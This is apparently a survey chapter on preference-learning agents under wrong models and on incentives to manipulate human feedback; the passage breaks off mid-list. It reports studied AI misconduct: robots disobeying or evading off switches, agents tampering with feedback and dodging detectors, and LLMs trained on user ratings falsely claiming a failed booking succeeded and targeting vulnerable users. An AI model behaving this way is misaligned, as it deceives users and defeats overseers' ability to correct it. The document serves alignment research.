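Suppose the person subtracts 1 point for every step with the mug over the laptop and 2 points for every step near their elbow. The coffee robot has no feature for the elbow. It has two candidate rewards, which it considers equally likely: the person minds coffee over the laptop (by 1 point per step), or they don't mind it. The robot can ask about two pairs of equally long routes:

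- Empty table: one route crosses the laptop for two steps and the other avoids it.
- Occupied table: one route crosses the laptop for three steps, and the other avoids it but passes the person's elbow for three steps.

The table gives the probability, at $\beta = 1$, that the person picks the route over the laptop.

| Question | Predicted by "minds" | Predicted by "doesn't mind" | Real person | Information gain (bits) |
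|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty table | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Occupied table | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

When someone is at the table, they nearly always pick the route over the laptop, to protect their elbow. Each such answer multiplies the odds of "doesn't mind" by about 10.5, so five in a row raise the odds from even to about 130,000 to 1. The robot will then carry coffee over the laptop whenever that is slightly quicker, even if nobody is at the table. It will also stop asking, because it expects to learn almost nothing from another answer.

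"Doesn't mind" is a poor explanation of these answers, since it predicts a coin toss. It wins because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general rule for two candidates and repeated independent observations. The belief goes to certainty on the candidate with the smaller Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth:

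$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the real probability of answer $a$, and $q(a)$ is the probability predicted under the candidate. For the occupied table, the divergence is 0.50 for "doesn't mind" and 2.72 for "minds". Each answer therefore raises the log odds of "doesn't mind" over "minds" by the difference, about 2.2 on average, so more data only makes the robot more confident that the person doesn't mind.

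### Why chosen questions can be worse than random ones

A robot that maximises information gain will ask only about the occupied table, because the two candidates disagree more there. Suppose it asked about random scenes from its daily work instead, and someone sat at the table in one scene out of twenty. Most answers would then concern the laptop alone. The odds of "minds" would typically grow by a factor of about 1.2 per answer, and the robot would end up right about the laptop. (If the table were occupied more than about 13% of the time, random questions would mislead it too.)

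An active learner uses its model twice, to choose the data and to interpret them, as Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, point out. They split the average squared error of its predictions into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

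Here $f^*$ is the truth, $\bar f$ is the best model available to the learner, and $\hat f$ is the model it learns. The averages cover the situations the learner will have to work in. No choice of questions can reduce the first term. For example, even if the coffee robot settles on "minds", it will still brush past elbows. The second term measures how far the learned model is from the best available one. The third term increases the error if the two mistakes are in the same direction and reduces it if they offset each other.

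Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error. The bound grows with the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often it occurs in training. The coffee robot does 95% of its work at an empty table but never asks about empty tables, so this ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, illustrate the problem with a learner that fits a straight line to data from the curve $y = x^2$. The line is a tolerable fit if the data come from the whole range, but if they come from only part of it, the line fits badly elsewhere. A learner that knows the curve is a parabola does well with either sample. In their simulations, choosing data by information gain made predictions worse when the model was wrong,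 and the damage grew with the size of the model's error. For the linear models they studied, the best next input doesn't depend on earlier results, so a surprising result can't lead the learner to sample elsewhere. They found the same pattern in a simulated preference-learning experiment.

Active selection doesn't always do this kind of harm, and learners with wrong models don't always become certain. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that an agent with a wrong model can hold false beliefs that depend on its own actions, even if it never stops experimenting. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes cases in which each belief leads to actions whose results undermine that belief, so the agent never settles on one.

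### Preferences and biases

The coffee robot's list of possible rewards was too short, but a learner can also be wrong about how people turn what they want into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which stands for everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases. The person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$, and every possible reward function would produce $\pi$ when paired with some planner.

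In one poker example, Alice has a very strong hand and must decide whether to call or fold against Bob, who is playing confidently. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. The two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions.

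More observation doesn't solve the problem in general, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what they would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve it either. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain the behaviour, so do the reward $-R$ and a planner that pursues it exactly backwards, and a computer program needs only a few extra symbols to describe the second pair. One even simpler explanation is that the person wants nothing and just follows $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated, since it has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

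#### Whether direct questions help

The theorem also applies when the agent asks people directly. An answer is a kind of behaviour, so "yes, I mind coffee near my elbow" could come from someone who minds it or from someone who doesn't mind it and always says the opposite of what they think. To learn from the answer, the agent has to assume that people are mostly sincere and mostly know what they want.

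That is still easier to accept than assuming that everything people do is nearly optimal. Someone who checks their phone every few minutes may tell an assistant that they wish they didn't. An agent that only watched them would conclude that they love checking it. But an agent that hears the statement still needs a reason to give it more weight than the habit, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons *normative assumptions* because observation can't supply them. They also cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes how people judge their own values.

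Behaviour alone can't confirm the assumption that people are Boltzmann rational, so if that assumption is wrong in a way that still fits the data, no number of answers will reveal the mistake. This doesn't mean that practical systems will conclude that people want the opposite of what they pursue, since assuming Boltzmann rationality rules out that conclusion.

### Features that people neglect

A common and more manageable error is to assume that people pay equal attention to everything. Someone guiding a robot arm by hand may keep the mug upright on every trip but pass the laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the mug to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this with a separate $\beta_i$ for each feature:

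$$P(\xi) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Bigr)$$

If the person ignored feature $i$, then $\beta_i = 0$ and the demonstration $\xi$ has the same probability for every value of the weight $w_i$. A learner that assumes the person attended equally to all features will mistake this inattention for indifference ($w_i = 0$).

In one study, a robot uses a language model to remove features that are irrelevant to the task, then looks for those that vary unusually widely across demonstrations. It names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations. Twelve people taught a real robot arm with this guidance, with no guidance, and after watching what the robot had learned so far. The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature. But when the learning algorithm assumed that people paid equal attention to all features, the demonstrations given after the robot's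 explanation made the reward slightly worse.

#### Asking about the neglected features

In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. The robot first forms a belief about the weights from ten demonstrations, then edits it:

1. For features that the person taught well, it keeps what it learned.
2. For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
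3. For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight close to zero.

Most of the robot's remaining uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain produces pairs of routes that differ in those features. Without these edits, the robot would use its first questions to correct errors it had learned from the demonstrations.

In simulations of two robot tasks, the edited belief improved behaviour over standard active preference learning by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a task where the robot carries a utensil past a stove and a person. The demonstrations in that case had neglected the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

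The robot can also explain each question, for instance by saying that it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and asking the person to focus on that. In a study with 12 participants, the edited belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told participants what the robot's objectives were and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. The study shows that people can answer such questions well, but not how often a robot would find the right features to ask about on its own.

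Explanations can backfire. In the simulations with one neglected feature, results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then got worse. Answers about the laptop alone show that the person wants the mug kept away from it, but not how much extra tilt they would accept in return. As the robot became more certain about the laptop, it gave that feature too much weight compared with the others. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't yet tested this.

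### People who are still finding out what they want

Someone who has never had a robot bring them coffee may not know which route they would like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a game in which a person repeatedly requests one of several options without knowing their average rewards. The robot sees each request and can choose a different option. The person then sees the reward, but the robot doesn't.

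If the person already knew the best option and only made random mistakes, the robot could choose whatever they requested most often. If the person is still learning, this strategy can fail permanently. For example, the person might try the better of two options once, have bad luck and switch to the other. The robot would then take the repeated requests for the second option as a preference and keep choosing it, so the person would never find out that the first was better.

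Chan and colleagues ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds. They trained one robot to assist each type of simulated person, and another to assist someone who knows the best option but sometimes picks another by mistake. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person already knows |
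|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with some random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Balances trying and exploiting almost perfectly | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The robot that ignored learning did worse than no robot in four of the five cases. In a separate test with three of these types, five choices left such a learner with a worse estimate of the rewards than its initial guess. (The small loss in the last row of the middle column comes from imperfect training of the robot.)

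The second type of person does poorly alone because they never settle on an option. But their next request shows exactly whether the last reward was good, so a robot that knows their habit can do nearly as well as if it saw the rewards itself. Asking "how was that?" after each round would provide the same information. In a variant where the robot could also act first, the best policies had the robot try options so that the person could learn about them, then watch what the person chose, and then settle on one. So an agent should sometimes delay its questions until people have experience to base their answers on.

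All of these simulated people were simple programs whose rewards were fixed from the start. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the game to people who avoid risk. In a brief evaluation, a robot that knew about this bias could correct for it, though its job was easier because it could see the rewards.

#### When there is no finished answer

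A deeper objection is that people may have no complete reward function to discover. Suppose an agent asks someone what they really want, and they say "money" and confirm it when asked if they are sure. If people know their own reward function, the agent should now go and make money. But the answer may only summarise what matters to the person in familiar situations, where money usually brings comfort and respect. The agent would do better to describe cases where money brings neither, such as being rich but despised and unable to buy anything.

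On this view, the true reward partly results from working through such cases, and working through them differently might produce a different reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples support part of this. When researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. Questions are still useful when people have settled views, as most do about hot coffee on their laptop. But for unfamiliar or far-reaching choices, an agent that treats the first clear answer as final has a wrong model of the human, even if the answer is sincere.

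### What a wrong model does to deference

An agent that is confident in a wrong reward has less reason to obey. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. They define the *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward the robot can expect from using its own judgement:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{robot's choice}) - R(\text{human's order})]$$

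If the robot's model is right and the human sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot never has a negative $\Delta$. It treats orders as evidence about what the human wants, and sometimes disobeys them.

A missing feature can make $\Delta$ negative. Suppose the person orders the coffee robot to take the long detour. The short detour is quicker and also avoids the laptop, so if the robot has no feature for the person's elbow, the long detour isn't best under any reward function that favours speed. The robot will treat the order as a mistake and take the short detour, past the person's elbow. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but eventually did as well as possible.

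Misjudging how reliable the human is did less damage, at least for a robot that ignores its prior belief and picks the weights that best explain the orders. A wrong $\beta$, the human's assumed reliability, multiplies all the robot's estimated weights by the same number, which doesn't change its choices. If the robot also uses a prior belief, a wrong $\beta$ can change them.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a small programming error with serious consequences. A robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, someone has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot calculates 2 or 54. Since both values are greater than 1, that robot takes the risky action whatever the human says. Telling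 it the correct value of $\theta$ doesn't help, because it puts the value into the wrong formula.

The faulty robot therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all games, or 2.5 points per game on average. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average result is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot can decide whether to respond to it. The earlier result on waiting for approval doesn't apply, because it relies on the robot having correct beliefs.

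If the designers force the robot to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if a faulty robot finds a route on which the human can't use the switch. Carey also considers giving a robot that shuts down the same reward it would have gained by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, but doesn't solve how to keep the robot from getting around it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general negative result for agents that simply maximise expected reward.

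### Defences

#### Adding more candidates

Suppose the coffee robot had also given the true reward an initial probability of 1%. Ten answers in favour of the route over the laptop would have raised it to about 93%. Milli and colleagues' simulations also suggest that having too many features is safer than too few. But richer models need more answers and, as Lang and Forré found, can be more ambiguous. Carey adds that no agent can reason about every possible world and reward function, so designers will always leave something out.

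An easier precaution is to assume that people's answers are noisier. Sloman and colleagues found that this reduces the harm from active selection. The coffee robot would still make its mistake, only more slowly. If it assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, each misleading answer would multiply the odds by 5.4 instead of 10.5.

Even a rough model of people who are still learning can help a robot assist them. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that assumed people usually pick the option that has done best so far helped all four types of simulated people who had room to improve, though some other wrong models of learning did harm.

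#### Keeping the questions representative

Even if the coffee robot chose half of its questions at random, more than half of all its questions would still be about an occupied table. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) corrects this imbalance by giving more weight to answers the learner was unlikely to request. With suitable weights, occupied tables would count for 5% of the evidence, as in daily use. This correction provably works for learners that sort items into two classes. *Not All are Made Equal* (2019) achieves something similar for another family of learners by overriding the learner's usual rule for choosing questions on a shrinking share of them.

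Tang and colleagues instead change the selection rule to favor questions that are informative, resemble the situations in which the learner will work, and are likely to push the learner's errors against the model's built-in bias. In their experiments, this did better than using information gain alone. All these methods help a learner make the best of a wrong model without correcting it, so the coffee robot would be right about the laptop but would still not account for elbows.

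#### Checking whether any candidate fits

The coffee robot could have noticed that something was wrong. Under the candidate it favoured, each answer was equally likely to go either way, so the chance of ten identical answers was about 1 in 500. If the robot had compared its predictions with the answers, as well as comparing the candidates with one another, it would have had good reason to doubt both candidates.

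Milli and colleagues tested a check of this kind. Their robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether any reward function it can represent would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this test, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when its reward model was missing features, and equally well when no features were missing.

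Carey shows how such a check can miss an error. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same. It will predict the human's choices perfectly, pass the check, and then always perform the bad action. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a completely wrong reward can fit the behaviour perfectly when paired with a suitable planner. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence that the model is right, though failing it is still a good reason to ask more questions or defer to people.

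#### Asking about the features themselves

Once a check has failed, the most useful question may be why the person chose as they did. An answer such as "Because the other route goes past my elbow" gives the coffee robot the feature it lacks. More comparisons could not do this while the robot has only two candidates. Merker and colleagues mention an earlier method that asks people which features made them prefer a trajectory. Their own method has the best experimental support among these defences, including tests with real people, but its robots ask only about features already on a list. An open question could add to that list if the robot can turn the answer into something it can measure.

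## When the agent can influence the answer

People's answers depend partly on who asks, when, and in what words. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists ways an agent could exploit this. It could ask leading questions, wait until someone is tired, or pick the person most likely to give a particular answer. A more capable agent could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and supply the answers itself. Whether an agent has a reason to do any of this depends on how it learns from the answers.

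### A leading question

An article by Paul Christiano on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, describes a robot that has to deliver an item to the user's home or office and doesn't know which the user wants. Suppose a correct home delivery is worth 10, a correct office delivery is worth 6, and a wrong delivery is worth 0. The robot considers both wishes equally likely.

If the robot doesn't ask, its best option is home delivery, worth 5 on average. If it asks "home or office?" and the user answers honestly, it can expect $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$.

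The robot could also say, "Most people prefer home delivery, so shall I bring it to your home?" Suppose every user says yes to this, whatever they wanted before. What the robot expects from this leading question depends on how it interprets the answer:

- A robot that takes answers at face value treats home delivery as correct once the user has said "home". It is certain to hear "home", so it expects 10.
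- A robot that models the effect of its wording knows that everyone says yes. The answer tells it nothing, the probability of "home" stays at 0.5, and it expects $0.5 \times 10 = 5$.

Only the first robot prefers the leading question. By its own calculation it gains 2 points over the neutral question, but its users really get 5 on average, which is 3 points less.

Slight pressure is enough to create the incentive. If the leading question makes a fraction $q$ of the users who want office delivery say "home", the first robot expects $8 + 2q$, while the second expects the true average, $8 - 3q$. A policy trained to maximise the first robot's score will drift towards whatever wording gets more people to say "home", even if nobody designs it to apply pressure.

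### Cake or death

Armstrong's best-known example of this problem, "Cake or Death", is named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether it should bake people cakes or kill them, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake is worth 1 if cake is right, and each death is worth 1 if death is right. Before acting, the agent can ask its programmer which is right, without penalty.

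In the naive form of the problem, the agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks and hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, while causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Christiano's robot makes the same mistake. If it currently leans towards home delivery, it will take a detour to avoid a user who might send it to the office.

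The agent should instead judge each outcome by the values that are correct in that outcome:

$$\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid e, a) \sum_u P(C(u) \mid w)\, u(w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible course of events, $e$ is the evidence so far, $u$ is a utility function that scores whole courses of events, and $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct one. A cake baked after the answer "cake" now counts as 1, and three deaths after the answer "death" count as 3. The blog post *Cake, or death!* gives the value of asking as $(1+3)/2 = 2$, so the agent asks.

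This formula still allows a more sophisticated form of the problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it causes three deaths, for a utility of 1.5. Its values change only when it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. If it could instead make three cakes or cause only one death, it would give up some utility to have "cake" confirmed.

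The agent may also be able to choose whom to ask. In *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, the world contains a hundred people called Harry, who all answer "cake", and one Gertrude, who answers "death". An agent that believes whatever it hears, and finds killing people easier than making cakes, has a reason to look for Gertrude because her answer would give it the easier objective.

#### The condition that rules this out

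An agent that learns properly can't predict which way its beliefs will move. Armstrong turns this into a condition on every action $a$ and every utility function $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[P(C(u)) \mid a] = P(C(u))$$

The left side is the probability the agent expects, on average, to assign to $u$ after the action. A neutral question about deliveries satisfies the condition because it moves the probability of "home" from 0.5 to 1 or 0 with equal chances, so the average stays at 0.5. For the robot that takes answers at face value, the leading question moves the probability to 1 every time.

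The condition isn't quite strong enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to make three of the easier one, worth $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Now a reliable source is about to say that the right option is the harder one. After hearing this, the agent would make one of the harder thing, for 1. It would rather not hear it, and *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* adds that it would even prefer to manipulate or murder the speaker. Yet cake and death each have a probability of 0.5 before and after the statement, so the condition holds. Armstrong therefore requires it to hold given any fact $h$ as well, such as "cakes are hard to make":

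$$\mathbb{E}[P(C(u) \mid h, a)] = P(C(u) \mid h)$$

### Riggable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, generalised these examples. They describe a learning process as any rule that takes a complete history $h$ of actions and observations and gives a probability to each reward function $R$, where $R$ scores the whole history. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

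$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\Bigl[\sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R\Bigr],$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, from any point onwards. If the agent can shift it by choosing a different policy, the process is *riggable*. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it.

The main example in "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" is a child who will adopt the career recommended by the first parent they ask. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 and being a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on what, the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

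If the parents answer independently and the child can't predict either answer, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. Such processes can go wrong too. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and rewards it if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. Each reward still has a probability of 0.5, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. (The conditional version of Armstrong's requirement excludes this. Given heads, the swap lowers the probability of the reward for a white win from 1 to 0.)

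A riggable process can lead an agent to choose something that is worse under every reward function it is considering. If asking the mother subtracts a point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because that gives a reward of $10 - 1 = 9$ and asking the father gives only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can produce this kind of behaviour if the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

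In another experiment, agents were trained on a small grid with the father near the starting square, the mother further away, money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The mother's answer counts as correct. An ordinary agent accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, while a "counterfactual" agent pursues the goal the mother would give if the agent went straight to her.

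| What the agent knows | What the ordinary agent does | Return it expects | True return | Return of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
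| The parents agree | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows, while in the second it avoids a question because it knows the answer.

The counterfactual agent does better because no action can change what the mother would have said. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can write its own note, but that note is not evidence of what the person would have written. However, the designers have to define "asking" and "the mother" precisely beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues also note that a process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. This makes it hard to combine the remedy with the freedom to correct an agent later.

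An unriggable process doesn't protect people from every kind of manipulation. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a summary of the paper, describes an agent that is certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. The agent can't change its reward function, but it has an incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling.

### Whether a Bayesian agent would rig its answers

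In an assistance game, the true reward is fixed before the robot acts. Rohin Shah argues in the discussion of *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences* that the best policy therefore never rigs what it learns. The robot's beliefs have to follow the rules of probability, so it can't shift them predictably. He contrasts this with a design in which one component infers the reward by a fixed rule and another learns to maximise that inferred reward. The second component can discover effects that the rule doesn't account for, such as those of leading questions, and use them to push the inference towards an easy reward. When one system does both jobs, it discounts answers that it knows it caused.

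Christiano had made a similar argument when Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) predicted that assistance games would lead to manipulation. A robot that doesn't know its actions affect what people say has no reason to choose actions for that effect, and a robot that does know won't treat the resulting answers as evidence. Christiano couldn't construct a Bayesian agent that fell between these two cases.

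In the same discussion, Jessica Taylor worked through an example in which a robot considers giving someone heroin. The robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. The robot assumes that people report their preference correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have had the drug. Giving heroin is then worth $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 5 = -1$ and provides no extra information, so the robot doesn't do it.

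Armstrong replied that a robot might correctly predict that people who have been given heroin ask for more, and still assume that people are always rational. It would then need a reward function that fits both facts. One that does is that the person likes the combination of having heroin and having had it forced on them. A robot that believed this would expect to do well by forcing the drug on someone, without breaking any rule of probability. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* writes this kind of reward as

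$$R = I\,R_1 + (1 - I)\,R_2$$

where $I$ is 1 if the robot has manipulated the person and 0 otherwise. Formally the robot only learns a fixed fact about the person, but in practice it chooses which of the two rewards applies.

The delivery robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it knows that the leading question always produces "home", and assumes that users always say what they want. It must then conclude that users want home delivery when it asks in that way. It therefore expects 10 from the leading question, just like the robot that took answers at face value.

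Christiano objected that believing everything people say abandons the Bayesian approach as most people understand it. Armstrong considered it perfectly Bayesian but based on a bad assumption. Shah accepts that designers have to assume some connection between rewards and behaviour, and that the resulting policy can do badly if real people don't fit that assumption. Shah and Christiano are right that a robot with correct assumptions about people's answers gains nothing by rigging those answers. But the robot still needs correct assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't get them from observation alone.

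The robot also can't ignore every answer it has influenced. For example, telling a user that the office closes at noon makes the answer "home" more likely, but it is helpful. So designers have to specify which kinds of influence make an answer less trustworthy.

### Approval for actions the agent did not take

A different approach changes how the agent collects feedback, so that the agent doesn't need a correct model of its own influence. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues have the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that approval rating.

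Suppose an assistant can give a plain reply, which the user would rate 7, or a flattering one, which the user would rate 5. Flattery also puts the user in a good mood, which adds 4 to their next rating. If the user rates the reply they just received, flattery gets 9 and the plain reply gets 7, so the assistant learns to flatter. With *decoupled approval*, the user's good mood no longer depends on which reply they are rating. If the assistant flatters half the time, the mood adds an average of 2 to both ratings. The plain reply then averages 9 and flattery averages 7, so the assistant learns to reply plainly.

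The general argument is short. In the version that uses policy gradients, each update makes the rated action $k$ more likely in proportion to its rating, which is the true approval $\delta(k)$ plus a distortion $c$. Because $c$ comes from an independently chosen action, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k)]$$

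The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the distortion drops out.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game about collecting apples. The game records the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
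| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Judging by the last row, about 6% of episodes involve tampering even when the agent gains nothing from it. Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. An agent that maximises only its next rating has no reason to walk over to the blocks to prepare for later tampering, though it will use them if it happens to pass. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector missed.

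The approval in these tests came from a network trained on the true reward, and each result averages only two training runs. Real people would have to judge actions that nobody carried out, which can be harder than judging visible results. The proof also assumes that an action distorts all ratings by the same amount. Flattery might do that, but a sales pitch for home delivery raises approval only of home delivery. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that the method can still work if the agent seldom chooses actions that raise their own ratings.

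The paper compares its method with having a person rate each proposal before the agent carries it out. Because the rating comes first, the action can't affect it, but the wording of the proposal still can. An agent that seeks approval can therefore be as misleading as one that asks questions.

### Models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to influence the people who rate them. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

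In one task, the assistant tries to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The assistant often learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, a case of deceptive inflation. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This is similar to the leading question about deliveries, because the assistant steers the user away from a request it can't satisfy and towards one it can.

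In another task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows a model learning to raise its later ratings by changing what users do.

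The model could also learn to manipulate selectively. When only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave everyone else ordinary advice. Someone checking a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

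Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation. The apple-collecting agent similarly learned to get around its detector.

Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose which users would reward harmful replies. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but they don't show how common such users are or how often deployed assistants behave this way.

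In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), researchers had one model judge another's responses about public policy. It found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses when the tested model had been explicitly told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it hadn't. Models can produce such language, sometimes without being told to, but the comparison doesn't show that user feedback trains them to. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems which learn a person's preferences could gradually shift those preferences towards commercially or politically valuable ones. The paper presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

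In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small models that retrained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted during the day. The judge was a separate model that read the user's reaction and never changed, so the learner couldn't alter how it was judged. In a test where simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their task, 80% of the accepted attempts were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. These customers were polite about failures they couldn't see, so the result is evidence of misleading feedback, not of steering. But a fixed judge wouldn't prevent steering by an agent that learned which wording gets customers to thank it, because the judge would be reading their reactions correctly.

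## Getting language-model assistants to ask

Since ratings of single replies discourage questions, the obvious remedy is to let the conversation continue before asking for a rating. That is slow and expensive with real people, so most researchers simulate the user with another language model.

### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang and colleagues count how many people end up with the answer they wanted. Their data are factual questions that several people had answered, sometimes with different meanings in mind. Each distinct answer stands for one simulated user. The method has five steps:

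1. For each factual question, the system writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Each simulated user, who knows which answer they want, replies to every clarifying question.
3. A model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
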